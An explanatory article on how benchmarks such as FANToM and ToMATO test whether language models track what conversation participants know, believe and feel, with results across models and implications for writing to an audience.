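# Theory of mind in language models: how benchmarks test whether models track what others know, and what the results say about writing for an audience

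## What has to be tested: knowing what others know, and writing for them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to reason from them. People use it to guess why a friend has gone quiet, or to judge how much of a story a listener has already heard. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in apes and then in children. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have adapted the psychologists' tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The adapted tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

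The benchmarks matter in practice because a language model that drafts an email or summarises a meeting should choose what to include based on what the reader already knows. Except by luck, it can't choose well without some idea of what the reader knows. It also has to use that idea when it decides what to say and how to word it, and a model could fail to do so and write as if every reader knew what it knows.

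### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) work with a chimpanzee. They applied it to any animal or person that credits itself and others with mental states such as purposes, knowledge and beliefs. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assuming them makes it possible to predict what others will do. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling to get bananas that were out of reach in different ways. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

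Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. But they acknowledged that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, since she had climbed and reached for things all her life. Or she might have picked what she would do in the actor's place, which requires some idea of his purpose but not of his knowledge. They conceded that the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Tests of theory of mind have had the same problem ever since, because a correct answer can have more than one cause.

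In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner found a way to rule out one such cause. A child can predict what a person with a true belief will do from the facts alone, without thinking about beliefs, but the facts give the wrong prediction when the belief is false. In this literature, a false belief is one that differs from the facts and that the test-taker, who knows the facts, must attribute to someone else. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) retells Wimmer and Perner's task. A child sees a character put an object in one place and then sees the object move to another place while the character is away. The child has to say where the character will look.

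Baron-Cohen and his co-authors (1985) simplified the task for use with autistic children. The result was the Sally-Anne task, which Bloom and German (2000) describe as the standard version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child, who has watched all of this, must say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble and still believes it is where she left it. A child who says "the box" has answered from their own knowledge. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently correct, typically in the preschool years.

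Questions about such stories are classified by order, which *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the benchmarks, defines as the number of mental states the answerer has to attribute. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is first-order because it depends on what Sally thinks. "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is second-order because it depends on what Anne thinks Sally thinks. In the plain story, both answers are "the basket". The answers differ if Sally sees the move through the window and Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will then look in the box, but Anne still expects her to look in the basket. One benchmark in the survey, HI-TOM, goes up to the fourth order, which is about where Premack and Woodruff thought people become uncomfortable.

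### What makes a test valid

The false-belief task is one of many tests psychologists have used. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests and concluded that most do not require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state at all. They set two conditions for a valid test, which they call non-merging and mentalizing.

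Non-merging means that the answer must separate the other person's mind from the answerer's own. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark designed around both conditions, gives an example that fails this one. You and another person both believe that the TV remote is on the sofa, and someone asks you where that person thinks it is. "On the sofa" is correct, but the tester can't tell whether you reported the other person's belief or your own. The Sally-Anne task meets the condition because the child and Sally have different beliefs about where the marble is. A language model that reads a whole conversation is in the child's position whenever a character misses part of it.

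Kim and colleagues say a task tests mentalizing only if no simpler process can explain success. Their example of a failure is reading joy from laughter, since a person who sees someone laughing and says "happy" may only have matched a look to a word. The same objection applies to Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a well-known test for adults in which participants choose a word for the expression in a photograph of a pair of eyes. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that Quesque and Rossetti judged this test to fail the conditions and false-belief tasks to meet them. The Strange Stories test, which asks participants to explain why a character in a short story said something that was not literally true, also meets them.

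Scores on the Eyes test and the Strange Stories are barely related, which suggests that the two tests don't measure a single ability. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports an average correlation of 0.089 across 27 samples, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The article uses this figure to dispute the claim in its title, and the figure is also a reason not to average different "theory of mind" tasks into a single score.

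A written test can give away the answer. If a story includes a sentence such as "Carlos did not see this," the model no longer has to infer what Carlos knows. A model that can track what others know may also fail a test for some other reason. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that both success and failure can have unintended reasons. Bloom and German had made a similar point about children. To pass the Sally-Anne task, a child must not only understand false beliefs but also follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both hiding places. A child who wrongly answers "the box" may just have lost track of the story.

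The word "mentalizing" has a second use, as a name for the ability itself. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024), 45 researchers recommended this use and kept "theory of mind" for the everyday theory that people hold about how minds work. Quesque explained in The Transmitter's *The case for redefining ‘theory of mind’* that people either have a theory or don't, whereas they can be better or worse at the ability. Most work on language models still calls the ability "theory of mind".

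### Audience design and the curse of knowledge

Speakers use theory of mind when they tailor what they say to a listener's needs. Linguists and psychologists call this audience design, an idea that Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, credit to Bell (1984) and to Clark and Murphy (1982). They cite an experiment by Isaacs and Clark (1987) in which people described postcards of New York scenes to a partner. Speakers used bare place names once they believed the partner was a fellow New Yorker, and gave other partners fuller descriptions. The better wording depends on the listener, because a bare name doesn't help someone who has never seen the city and a full description wastes a local's time.

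In Wu and Cai's account, the speaker estimates P(m | u), the probability that this particular listener will arrive at the message m on hearing the utterance u. The speaker then chooses an utterance by weighing that probability for the intended message against the effort of saying it. Extra effort is more worthwhile when the listener is less able. For instance, parents who told a picture-book story to their own children used names and full noun phrases instead of "he" or "she" more often when the child was younger.

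People who can do all this still fail to do it reliably. One cause is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about, speaking as, or speaking to someone who knows less. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) found it in adults, using a harder version of the Sally-Anne task. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) describes the task. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the four containers, putting a red one where the blue one was. One group of participants read that the violin went into the red container, and another read only that it went into "another container". Everyone then gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container.

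Vicki doesn't know about the move in either case, so the two groups should have given the same answers. Those who knew where the violin was gave the red container 34%, while those who didn't know gave it 23%. For the blue container, where Vicki had left the violin, the figures were 59% and 71%.

The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments with larger samples and estimated it at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports a figure in between, 0.31. So adults who stop to estimate probabilities are only slightly biased by what they know. The bias may be stronger in small children. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* describes a study in which two-and-a-half-year-olds could say where a girl would look for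 her apple if they did not know where it now was, but those who did know pointed to its real location. Other studies that hid the object's location from the child have had mixed results.

Private knowledge can also affect how speakers choose words in conversation. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), some sixty people named objects on a grid for a computer voice, knowing that this partner could not see the grey squares. Suppose the target was a small bone. If both could see a larger bone, the speaker needed to say "the small bone". If the larger bone lay on a grey square, "the bone" was enough because the partner saw only one, but participants still said "small" almost as often. The statistical model estimated that, compared with grids with no larger bone, the log-odds of saying "small" were 8.9 higher when the larger bone was hidden from the partner and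 9.6 higher when both could see it. The unneeded word does little harm, but it shows that speakers were describing their own view of the grid.

Listeners may have the same difficulty. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had participants follow instructions from a "director" in a game, and argued from the results that adults do not reliably use theory of mind to interpret what others do. This evidence is weaker, because Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the game reliably tests theory-of-mind use, and participants in another experiment performed the same when a camera replaced the director.

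### From access to wording

Researchers use two terms to distinguish knowing about another agent's mind from acting on that knowledge. The first, literal theory of mind, is the ability to answer correctly when asked what another agent believes or will do. A child shows it by saying that Sally will look in the basket.

Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose one's actions or words to fit what another agent believes or will do. For example, a child who wants Sally to find her marble shows this ability by telling her about the box as she comes in.

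Writing well for someone after hearing a conversation takes several steps, which a small example can separate. A team meets on Monday and agrees to send a customer survey on Thursday. Omar, who will load the addresses on Wednesday evening, then leaves for another call. After he has gone, the company's lawyer objects to question 6. The team postpones the survey to the following Tuesday and starts calling the trimmed version "the short form". Somebody gives a language model the transcript and asks it to write to Omar.

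| Step | In Omar's case | A mistake at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access to what | He heard the Thursday date and missed everything after it | Counting him as present throughout because he spoke at the start |
| What each person therefore believes | He believes that the survey goes out on Thursday | Noting that he left, yet assuming that he expects Tuesday |
| What each person will do | He will load the addresses on Wednesday | Expecting him to wait |
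| What the reader needs to learn | The new date, the change to his own task, and briefly why | Summarising the half that he attended |
| In what words | "Next Tuesday instead of this Thursday" | "We're going with the short form" |

A good message would be "The survey goes out next Tuesday instead of this Thursday, so please don't load the addresses on Wednesday. Legal wants question 6 removed first."

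Most benchmarks test the first two steps. FANToM, for example, tests whether a model can tell who in a conversation knows a fact and what a character who was out of the room would believe about it. Chen and colleagues found that benchmarks cover beliefs more than any other mental state, and that the model is nearly always a passive observer that reads about people without interacting with them. The question "Where will Sally look?" is about an action, the third step, but the action follows so directly from Sally's belief that the question mainly tests the belief. The model doesn't have to decide what to tell Sally or how to say it.

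Success at one step does not establish the next. Children at the age when most pass the false-belief task correctly say that a character does not know that a certain die is also an eraser. But when an experimenter asks where he will go to get an eraser, they choose the die as often as the ordinary eraser. Adults understand that beliefs can be false, as *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* points out, but knowing where the violin is still distorts their predictions about Vicki. Language models can also answer a question about someone's belief correctly and then fail to act on that answer. A good message does not prove that the earlier steps took place, either. A model that explains everything to everyone will serve Omar well enough without working out what he missed, and a tester will notice only by asking it to write to someone who stayed until the end.

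## Testing who knows what in a conversation: FANToM

Before anyone can write Omar a useful message, they have to notice that he missed the second half of the meeting. FANToM tests whether a language model can tell what someone who missed part of a conversation does and doesn't know. It has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations in which people come and go while the others keep talking. Kim and colleagues presented the benchmark at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2023, and researchers were still running it on new models in October 2026.

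FANToM uses conversations because people talking to each other, unlike the narrators of stories, rarely mention that somebody missed something, so the model has to work out who heard what.

### Building a conversation with a gap in it

Language models wrote nearly all of the material. Kim and colleagues gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, a topic such as pets and two or three characters who had just met at a social event. The characters discussed the topic's subtopics (such as breeds and favourite foods, for pets) in random order. Up to five people could take part at once.

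At each new subtopic, a script picked characters to leave or join the conversation. A character who left gave one of 64 stock reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter, and the others kept talking. When the character came back, they said something like "Hey, I'm back" and asked what the others were discussing. The prompt for this part told InstructGPT not to mention the details of the earlier talk, because the test depends on the returning character not knowing what they missed.

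GPT-4 read the part of the conversation that a character had missed and the part after their return, then summarised what came up only in the missed part. From that summary it wrote three factual questions that need more than a yes or no answer. It then answered each question twice, once using the part that the character missed (the full answer) and once using only the part that they were present for (the limited answer).

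In Kim and colleagues' example, Linda, David, Sally and Kailey are chatting. While Kailey is away getting a coffee, the others discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. The factual question is "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The full answer is that Linda has a golden retriever, and the limited answer is that there is no information about the breed.

GPT-4 then rewrote the two answers as beliefs. The omniscient view, "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever", would be right only if Kailey had heard everything. The other belief, "Kailey does not know the breed", fits what she heard. FANToM uses this material for six types of question.

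| Type of question | In Kailey's case | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | That she doesn't know, in any wording |
| Belief, multiple choice | The same question, with the two beliefs as options | "Kailey does not know the breed" |
| Answerability, list | Who can correctly answer "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David and Sally |
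| Answerability, yes or no | Can David answer it correctly? (repeated for each person) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally, no for Kailey |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David and Sally |
| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? (repeated for each person) | Yes for Linda, David and Sally, no for Kailey |

The answerability questions leave out the breed, so the model has to find it in the conversation before it can work out who heard it. The information-access questions include the breed, so the model only has to work out who heard it. Otherwise, all six question types depend on who was there when the breed came up.

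Sometimes the limited answer is a mistaken belief rather than "doesn't know". In another conversation, Anna says that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina joins afterwards and hears Anna say that upbeat songs motivate her. The answer marked correct is that Gina believes Anna's motivation came from the music. The model has to infer this mistaken belief from what Gina heard, which is harder than noticing that she missed something. The answer is also more debatable, since Gina might have no opinion.

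Some belief questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the breed. FANToM has 703 factual questions. On average, each comes with about two belief questions, which the model answers in both formats, and yes-or-no questions about nearly four people.

Because models wrote the material, three crowdworkers checked each conversation. No conversation was called incoherent by a majority, and Kim and colleagues revised the ten that at least one worker had called incoherent. Workers also checked the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and about 8.6% of the question sets were removed as a result.

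A tester can run the benchmark with short or full inputs. The short input contains only the part in which the relevant person leaves and comes back, about 14 turns or 300 words on average. The full input is the whole conversation, about 25 turns, and the model has to find the relevant part itself.

A model might answer belief questions by finding the passage that shares the most words with the question and repeating it. Kim and colleagues therefore made the wrong belief share more words with the conversation than the right one does. Kim (2023) explains in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* that a model copying the most relevant information into its answer gets the factual question right and the belief question wrong.

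### How the scoring works

Free answers are the hardest to mark. Kim and colleagues used SentenceBERT, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Let r be the model's response, k the belief that fits what Kailey heard, and o the omniscient belief. The response counts as correct if

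cos(r, k) > cos(r, o).

This rule would accept some nonsense, because a response that merely repeats the characters' names can happen to be closer to k. So for the responses that pass, Kim and colleagues also report word overlap as a token F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the response's words that are in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the response. Suppose the response is "Kailey does not know what breed Linda's dog is" and the reference is "Kailey does not know the breed". Leaving out "the", the reference has five words, and all five are among the nine in the response. Precision is 5/9, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.71. The response is correct, so a middling F1 score doesn't by itself indicate a mistake.

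The other types are simpler to mark. In the multiple-choice question, the model has to pick the belief that fits what the person heard, and guessing would be right half the time. A list must include everyone who knows and nobody who doesn't, so a model that names Linda and David but forgets Sally gets no credit. For the yes-or-no questions, a script looks for phrases such as "knows" or "does not know", and the reported score is a weighted F1 over the yes and no answers.

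FANToM also has an All score, which a model earns for a fact only if it correctly answers every type of question about that fact, apart from the free-answer question. A stricter version, All*, also includes the free-answer question. Kim and colleagues use the plain All score to compare models with people because they did not give people the free-answer questions.

A model can do well on each question type and still score low on All, because All depends on how its mistakes are distributed as well as how many it makes. With four people in the conversation, one fact comes with roughly twelve questions: two about beliefs, two that ask for lists, and eight yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gets each of these right 90% of the time and its mistakes fall at random. It will get all twelve right for 28% of the facts (0.9¹²). If it instead got every question wrong for one fact in ten and every question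 right for the rest, it would score 90%.

People's mistakes cluster in the same question sets. The human figures come from 32 sets and correspond to two wrong belief answers, three wrong answerability lists and three wrong information-access lists. These eight mistakes fell in only four sets. Someone who misreads a conversation tends to get several questions about it wrong.

The models' mistakes were more scattered. A model might choose "Kailey does not know the breed" and then include Kailey in the list of people who know it. Kim and colleagues use the term "illusory theory of mind" for cases where a model gets one question right but fails another that needs the same reasoning about who knows what. They argue that the lists are prerequisites for the belief question, because working out what Kailey believes about the breed depends on knowing whether she heard it. A model that gets the belief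 question right and the list wrong probably reached its answer some other way.

A model could also score well by always choosing the belief that sounds less informed. In conversations where somebody missed the fact, the correct choice is always that person's belief, so this strategy would score 100 on this type of question. To catch this, the benchmark includes a control task of questions about facts that everybody heard.

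### The 2023 results

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen models, and all did much worse than people. These are the main results on short inputs, in percent. "Step by step" means the prompt included "let's think step by step", which makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

| | Belief, multiple choice | Answerability, list | Information access, list | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
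| GPT-4, June | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, June, step by step | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4, October | 68.4 | 36.3 | 21.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, October, step by step | 74.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 | 14.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

The human scores come from eleven student volunteers. They answered the multiple-choice belief questions and the two list questions, but not the yes-or-no questions, which would have repeated the lists. Their All score therefore covers fewer questions than the models' does, and it is a rough figure because it is based on only 32 question sets.

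In June, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning answered every question correctly for about one fact in eight (its All score). Its scores on individual question types would have suggested a fairly competent model, with 85.9 and 90.3 on the two kinds of yes-or-no question and 73.3 on questions about beliefs. By October, the All score of a model with the same version name was about two thirds lower without step-by-step reasoning and nearly half lower with it. Anyone comparing a new model with GPT-4 should rerun GPT-4 if possible, or at least say which month's score they are using.

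Flan-T5-XL, a much weaker model from Google, scored 0.1 on All before any special training. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on some of FANToM's conversations and tested it on topics it had not seen. Its All score rose to 53.7, double GPT-4's best, though it still failed on nearly half of the facts. The conversations all follow the same template, in which somebody announces that they are leaving and later announces that they are back, and a model can learn to look for those announcements. A high score from a model trained on FANToM or something similar is therefore weak evidence of how well it would keep track of a real meeting. Kim and colleagues say the benchmark is for evaluation only.

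Scores were lower on full conversations. GPT-4's June score with step-by-step reasoning fell from 26.6 to 15.4, and the fine-tuned model's score fell from 53.7 to 47.1. GPT-4's October scores on full conversations are best left out of any comparison because they are identical in all twelve columns with and without step-by-step reasoning, presumably because of a copying error.

### Where the models went wrong

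When models got a list wrong, they more often included someone who had been absent than left out someone who had been present. This is the error to expect from a reader that has the whole conversation and forgets that Kailey didn't hear all of it. On the yes-or-no questions, models more often made the opposite mistake, saying that someone didn't know a fact they had heard. The question format therefore affected which kind of error was more common, as well as the number of errors.

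Models also did worse on the lists than on the choice between two beliefs. Part of this gap comes from the format. With four people, there are sixteen possible lists, counting the empty one, so a guess is right one time in sixteen, versus one in two for the choice. But people did almost as well on the lists as on the choice, so the format need not make the questions much harder for a reader who has followed the conversation.

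Step-by-step reasoning helped unevenly. It raised the June version of GPT-4's scores by 27 points on listing who had access to information, 7 points on multiple-choice belief questions and 1 point on free-answer belief questions. It mainly stopped models from naming people who had been absent, but most models also left out more of the people who had been present, perhaps because they had become more cautious about naming anyone. The share of characters for whom ChatGPT answered all six types of question correctly fell from 35.0% to 31.5%.

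Second-order questions were easier for the models than first-order ones, the reverse of what one would expect. In October, GPT-4 scored 63.0 on second-order beliefs and 49.1 on first-order beliefs. Every model tested did better on second-order questions when answering without step-by-step reasoning, but ChatGPT and one version of InstructGPT did better on first-order questions when they used it.

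The example suggests why second-order questions might be no harder than first-order ones. As in the plain Sally-Anne story, both questions have the same answer, so a model can ignore David and still get the second-order one right. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar shortcuts in other benchmarks. In HI-TOM, for example, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions required separate evidence for each layer of belief. They wrote new questions in which every layer does need its own evidence, and second-order questions were then harder, as is usual. The average score of four models, including GPT-6 Sol, fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 44.6% on second-order ones. They did not examine FANToM, but their results are a reason not to take a good second-order score on it as evidence of deeper reasoning. The shortcut doesn't explain why FANToM's second-order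 questions were easier, but the extra layer of wording may remind a model that the question is about somebody's belief.

### Newer models

Models did not improve steadily after 2023. Kim and colleagues later published results for fifteen more models, most of them from late 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o scored highest of these on All, at 2.0, well below GPT-4's score in June 2023. None of these runs used step-by-step reasoning.

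Claude 3 Opus shows the most extreme case of illusory theory of mind. It chose the right belief 79.2% of the time and scored 82.6 on the yes-or-no questions about information access, but it correctly listed the people who had the information only 0.8% of the time. On the control task, where everybody had heard the fact, it got 96.9% of these lists right. A model that always listed everyone in the conversation would produce much the same scores. Claude 3 Opus could tell that Kailey had missed something when a question named her, but it almost never left her out of a list.

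Since 2025, some reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have improved on earlier results, but others have not. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, ran 1,086 FANToM questions about 64 short conversations. GPT-4o answered every question correctly for 11.1% of the conversations when it answered directly and 40.7% when it reasoned step by step. Of two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 scored 37.9% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 1.9%, even at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o's 11.1% compares with 2.0% in the earlier run, which used more conversations, so small differences between runs mean little.

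de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reanalysed these figures. They suggest that reasoning models do better on FANToM mainly because they reach the right answer more consistently, which matters a great deal when one slip spoils the score, and not because they have a new way of thinking about minds. This fits the arithmetic of the All score, where a rise from 90% to 97% on each of twelve questions would take a model from 28 to 69. It doesn't explain o3-mini. de Haan and colleagues note that distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, did much worse than other reasoning models on FANToM, and they have no satisfactory explanation for it.

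The highest All scores so far come from a 2026 rerun on four of that year's frontier models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each scored above 60, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4. To save time and money, the evaluator used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, keeping the same mix of short and long conversations and of simpler and more complex beliefs. GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, replaced the original scripts and embeddings for marking answers.

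Models have improved since 2023, but by less than the rerun suggests. The rerun compares the new scores with GPT-4's 12.3, which it reports as the best All score of 2023. That was GPT-4's June score without step-by-step reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 26.6, which is the closer comparison for models that normally reason before they answer. The fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL had already reached 53.7.

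The questions also differed slightly, because the sample included facts that everybody had heard, whereas the 2023 scores are only for facts that somebody had missed. GPT-4o did far better on facts that everybody had heard, scoring 45.5 on All for those and 2.0 for the others. If the same is true of the 2026 models, their scores on missed facts alone would be lower than the published scores. The new marker may also have accepted correct answers that a script would have rejected, which would raise the scores without any change in the models. The human score of 87.5 is still about 20 points above GPT-5.5's, although some of the marked answers are open to dispute.

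The remaining errors followed two patterns. The first was assuming that latecomers knew what had been said before they arrived. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though Nathaniel had heard the story, apparently because Josue had told it to the group.

In the second pattern, models required explicit proof that a listener had taken something in. In one conversation, Tatianna joins Cheyenne, Jada and Cash and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada praises her for it while Cash is there, but GPT-5.5 treated Cash's belief as unsettled because nobody had stated it outright. This mostly affected the lists, where models tended to leave people out.

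The first mistake would lead a model to leave the new date out of a message to Omar, as if he already knew it. The second would lead it to explain the date to colleagues who were in the room when the team chose it. The first is usually worse for the reader, since Omar may go ahead and load the addresses. An evaluator who cares about writing should therefore count the two separately, which the All score doesn't do.

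In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found errors about latecomers when they tested four models on 324 of FANToM's belief questions. The models sometimes treated a character who had heard only the end of a discussion as having heard all of it. They also assumed that a latecomer knew an earlier remark if a later one was on a related subject. These errors persisted even when the models used a method that Lei and colleagues had designed to reconstruct each character's view of events.

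With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 88.0% of these belief questions correctly, Gemini-3-Flash 83.0%, Qwen3.5 81.5% and Gemma-4 68.8%. Three of the four were again better at second-order questions than at first-order ones, by 7 to 13 points, while GPT-5.4 was about two points better at first-order questions. These scores count each question separately, so they can't be compared with an All score.

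In October 2026, *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower result. It gave several models 1,805 two-option questions from FANToM and asked for the chosen option alone. GPT-5.6-Luna, set to low reasoning effort, averaged 72.2%. It scored 97.7% on the control questions, 77.4% on questions about who had access to information, and 24.2% on questions about beliefs, where random guessing would average 50%. On the belief questions, Luna chose the omniscient answer about three times in four, the same mistake as a child who says that Sally will look in the box. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, averaged 77.6% on the same 1,805 questions.

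Luna and GPT-5.4 are different models and answered different samples of questions, so reasoning may not fully explain why one scored 24.2% on beliefs and the other 88.0%. But it is the most obvious difference between the two set-ups, and step-by-step reasoning also helped GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025. A model that can work out what a reader missed when it has room to reason may not do so when it is set to answer quickly and cheaply, so anyone choosing settings for a writing assistant shouldn't rely on a benchmark score obtained with a different setting.

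### What the design leaves out

In FANToM, the model receives the whole transcript, or all of the relevant part, and is tested on whether it can keep what it has read apart from what Kailey heard. An assistant at work often has the opposite problem. It has read the transcript of Monday's meeting but not the message that someone sent Omar afterwards, and it may have to find out what he knows before it writes. FANToM can't measure how well a model does this. *AURA* (2026) tests a method that has an AI agent look for hidden information about what a person needs. The method brought no benefit on 400 FANToM questions, which the paper attributes to the text already containing everything needed to answer them.

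The speakers are strangers, which makes it clearer what each one knows. If Kailey were Linda's sister, she would probably know the breed even if she had been out of the room, and "Kailey does not know" would no longer be a safe answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding families, friends and co-workers. Such relationships are much of what a writer can know about a reader. Omar's colleagues share old projects and private abbreviations with him, so a message to them that ignored this shared background would be needlessly long.

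FANToM also assumes that everyone who was present when a fact came up still knows it, even twenty turns later, and that nobody forgets, misunderstands or gets distracted. The conversations are small talk in English on harmless topics. The questions are about who has a piece of information, and rarely about what people want or feel about it. ToMATO, a later benchmark, was designed to cover more of those wants and feelings.

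Finally, the model never writes to anyone in the conversation. It answers a tester's questions about Kailey, which tests literal theory of mind. The free-answer belief question comes closest to writing, but it is marked on whether the model reports her belief correctly. To test the later steps, a tester would only need to extend the same conversation and have the model supply Linda's next line after Kailey sits down again with her coffee. If that line were "He still chews everything", Kailey would have no way of knowing that Linda was talking about a dog.

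## Testing feelings, intentions and knowledge as well as beliefs: ToMATO

Before Linda says more to Kailey, it would help her to know not only what Kailey missed but also whether she is bored, wants to change the subject or is about to leave. ToMATO, a benchmark from the Japanese telecoms company NTT, tests models on characters' beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The characters misunderstand each other even though nobody leaves the room.

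In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier benchmarks on three points. The benchmarks covered few mental states other than beliefs, especially in second-order questions. They included false beliefs about the world or about other people's beliefs, but not about what someone feels or wants. The characters' personalities rarely affected the answer. ToMATO has about 5,400 questions on 753 two-person conversations. A language model wrote the conversations and the correct answers.

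### Hidden thoughts as an answer key

In FANToM, the correct answer depends on a record of who was present. No such record exists for what a person feels or wants, and asking people to report it is expensive, raises privacy problems and often gives inaccurate answers. Shinoda and colleagues instead had two copies of Llama-3-70B, an openly released Meta model, play the two characters and write down each character's thoughts.

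Each copy receives instructions that describe the scenario, both characters' names, ages and jobs, and the goal and personality of the character it plays. The other copy doesn't see that goal or personality. The scenarios come from SOTOPIA, an earlier system for testing how models behave in social situations such as persuading someone. Shinoda and colleagues used 160 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, which made 800 conversations.

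Before each remark, a copy writes a one-sentence thought in parentheses. The first few words are already there, and the model has to continue from them. Shinoda and colleagues call this inner-speech prompting, and these are the openings they used:

| Mental state | Thought about oneself | Thought about the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | I think | I think that she thinks |
| Intention | I will | I think that she will |
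| Desire | I want | I think that she wants |
| Emotion | I feel | I think that she feels |
| Knowledge | I know | I think that she knows |

Each conversation covers one kind of mental state. One character thinks about their own state, which gives first-order questions, and the other thinks about the first character's state, which gives second-order questions. Each character speaks seven times, because longer conversations became repetitive. A script deletes the thoughts before passing on the spoken words, so neither copy of the model receives the other's thoughts.

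Every thought then becomes the correct answer to a question with four options. The three wrong options are randomly picked from thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation. Shinoda and colleagues chose this method because wrong options written specially for a test tend to differ from the correct ones in ways a model can exploit, for instance by being shorter. The model being tested sees what the characters said, but not their thoughts, goals or personalities.

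This example is invented, not taken from the benchmark. Omar left Monday's meeting early and is now on the phone with Nina, who runs the survey. His private goal is to load the addresses on Wednesday. Her private goal is to have them checked before the survey's new date, which only her instructions mention. Omar's hidden thought is "I know that the survey goes out on Thursday", and he says he will load the addresses tomorrow evening. Nina's hidden thought is "I think that he knows we have moved the date", and she replies that there's no rush. The question is what Nina thinks Omar knows when she says this.

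| Option | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| He knows that they have moved the date | Nina's thought as she says it (correct) |
| He knows which addresses failed last time | Nina's thought earlier in the call |
| He knows whom to ask if the upload fails | Nina's thought later in the call |
| He knows that she is grateful for his help | Nina's thought as she says goodbye |

Three annotators checked each of the 800 conversations, and Shinoda and colleagues removed the 5.8% that a majority found inconsistent or harmful. They then kept a question only if a majority of annotators and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, both judged its marked answer to be the only correct one.

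GPT-4o mini rejected far more questions than the human annotators did. The annotators accepted 91.7% of the 11,200 original questions, or about 10,270, but only about 5,400 remain. Even allowing for the removed conversations, GPT-4o mini must have rejected more than 4,000 questions that the annotators had accepted. ToMATO also tests GPT-4o mini, so the filter may have favoured that model by removing questions it had trouble with.

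### Misunderstandings without an absence

In the example, Nina has a false belief even though she and Omar heard every word of the call. She thinks he knows about the new date, but he doesn't. All of ToMATO's false beliefs are second-order like this one, meaning that one person is wrong about what the other thinks, wants, feels, knows or will do.

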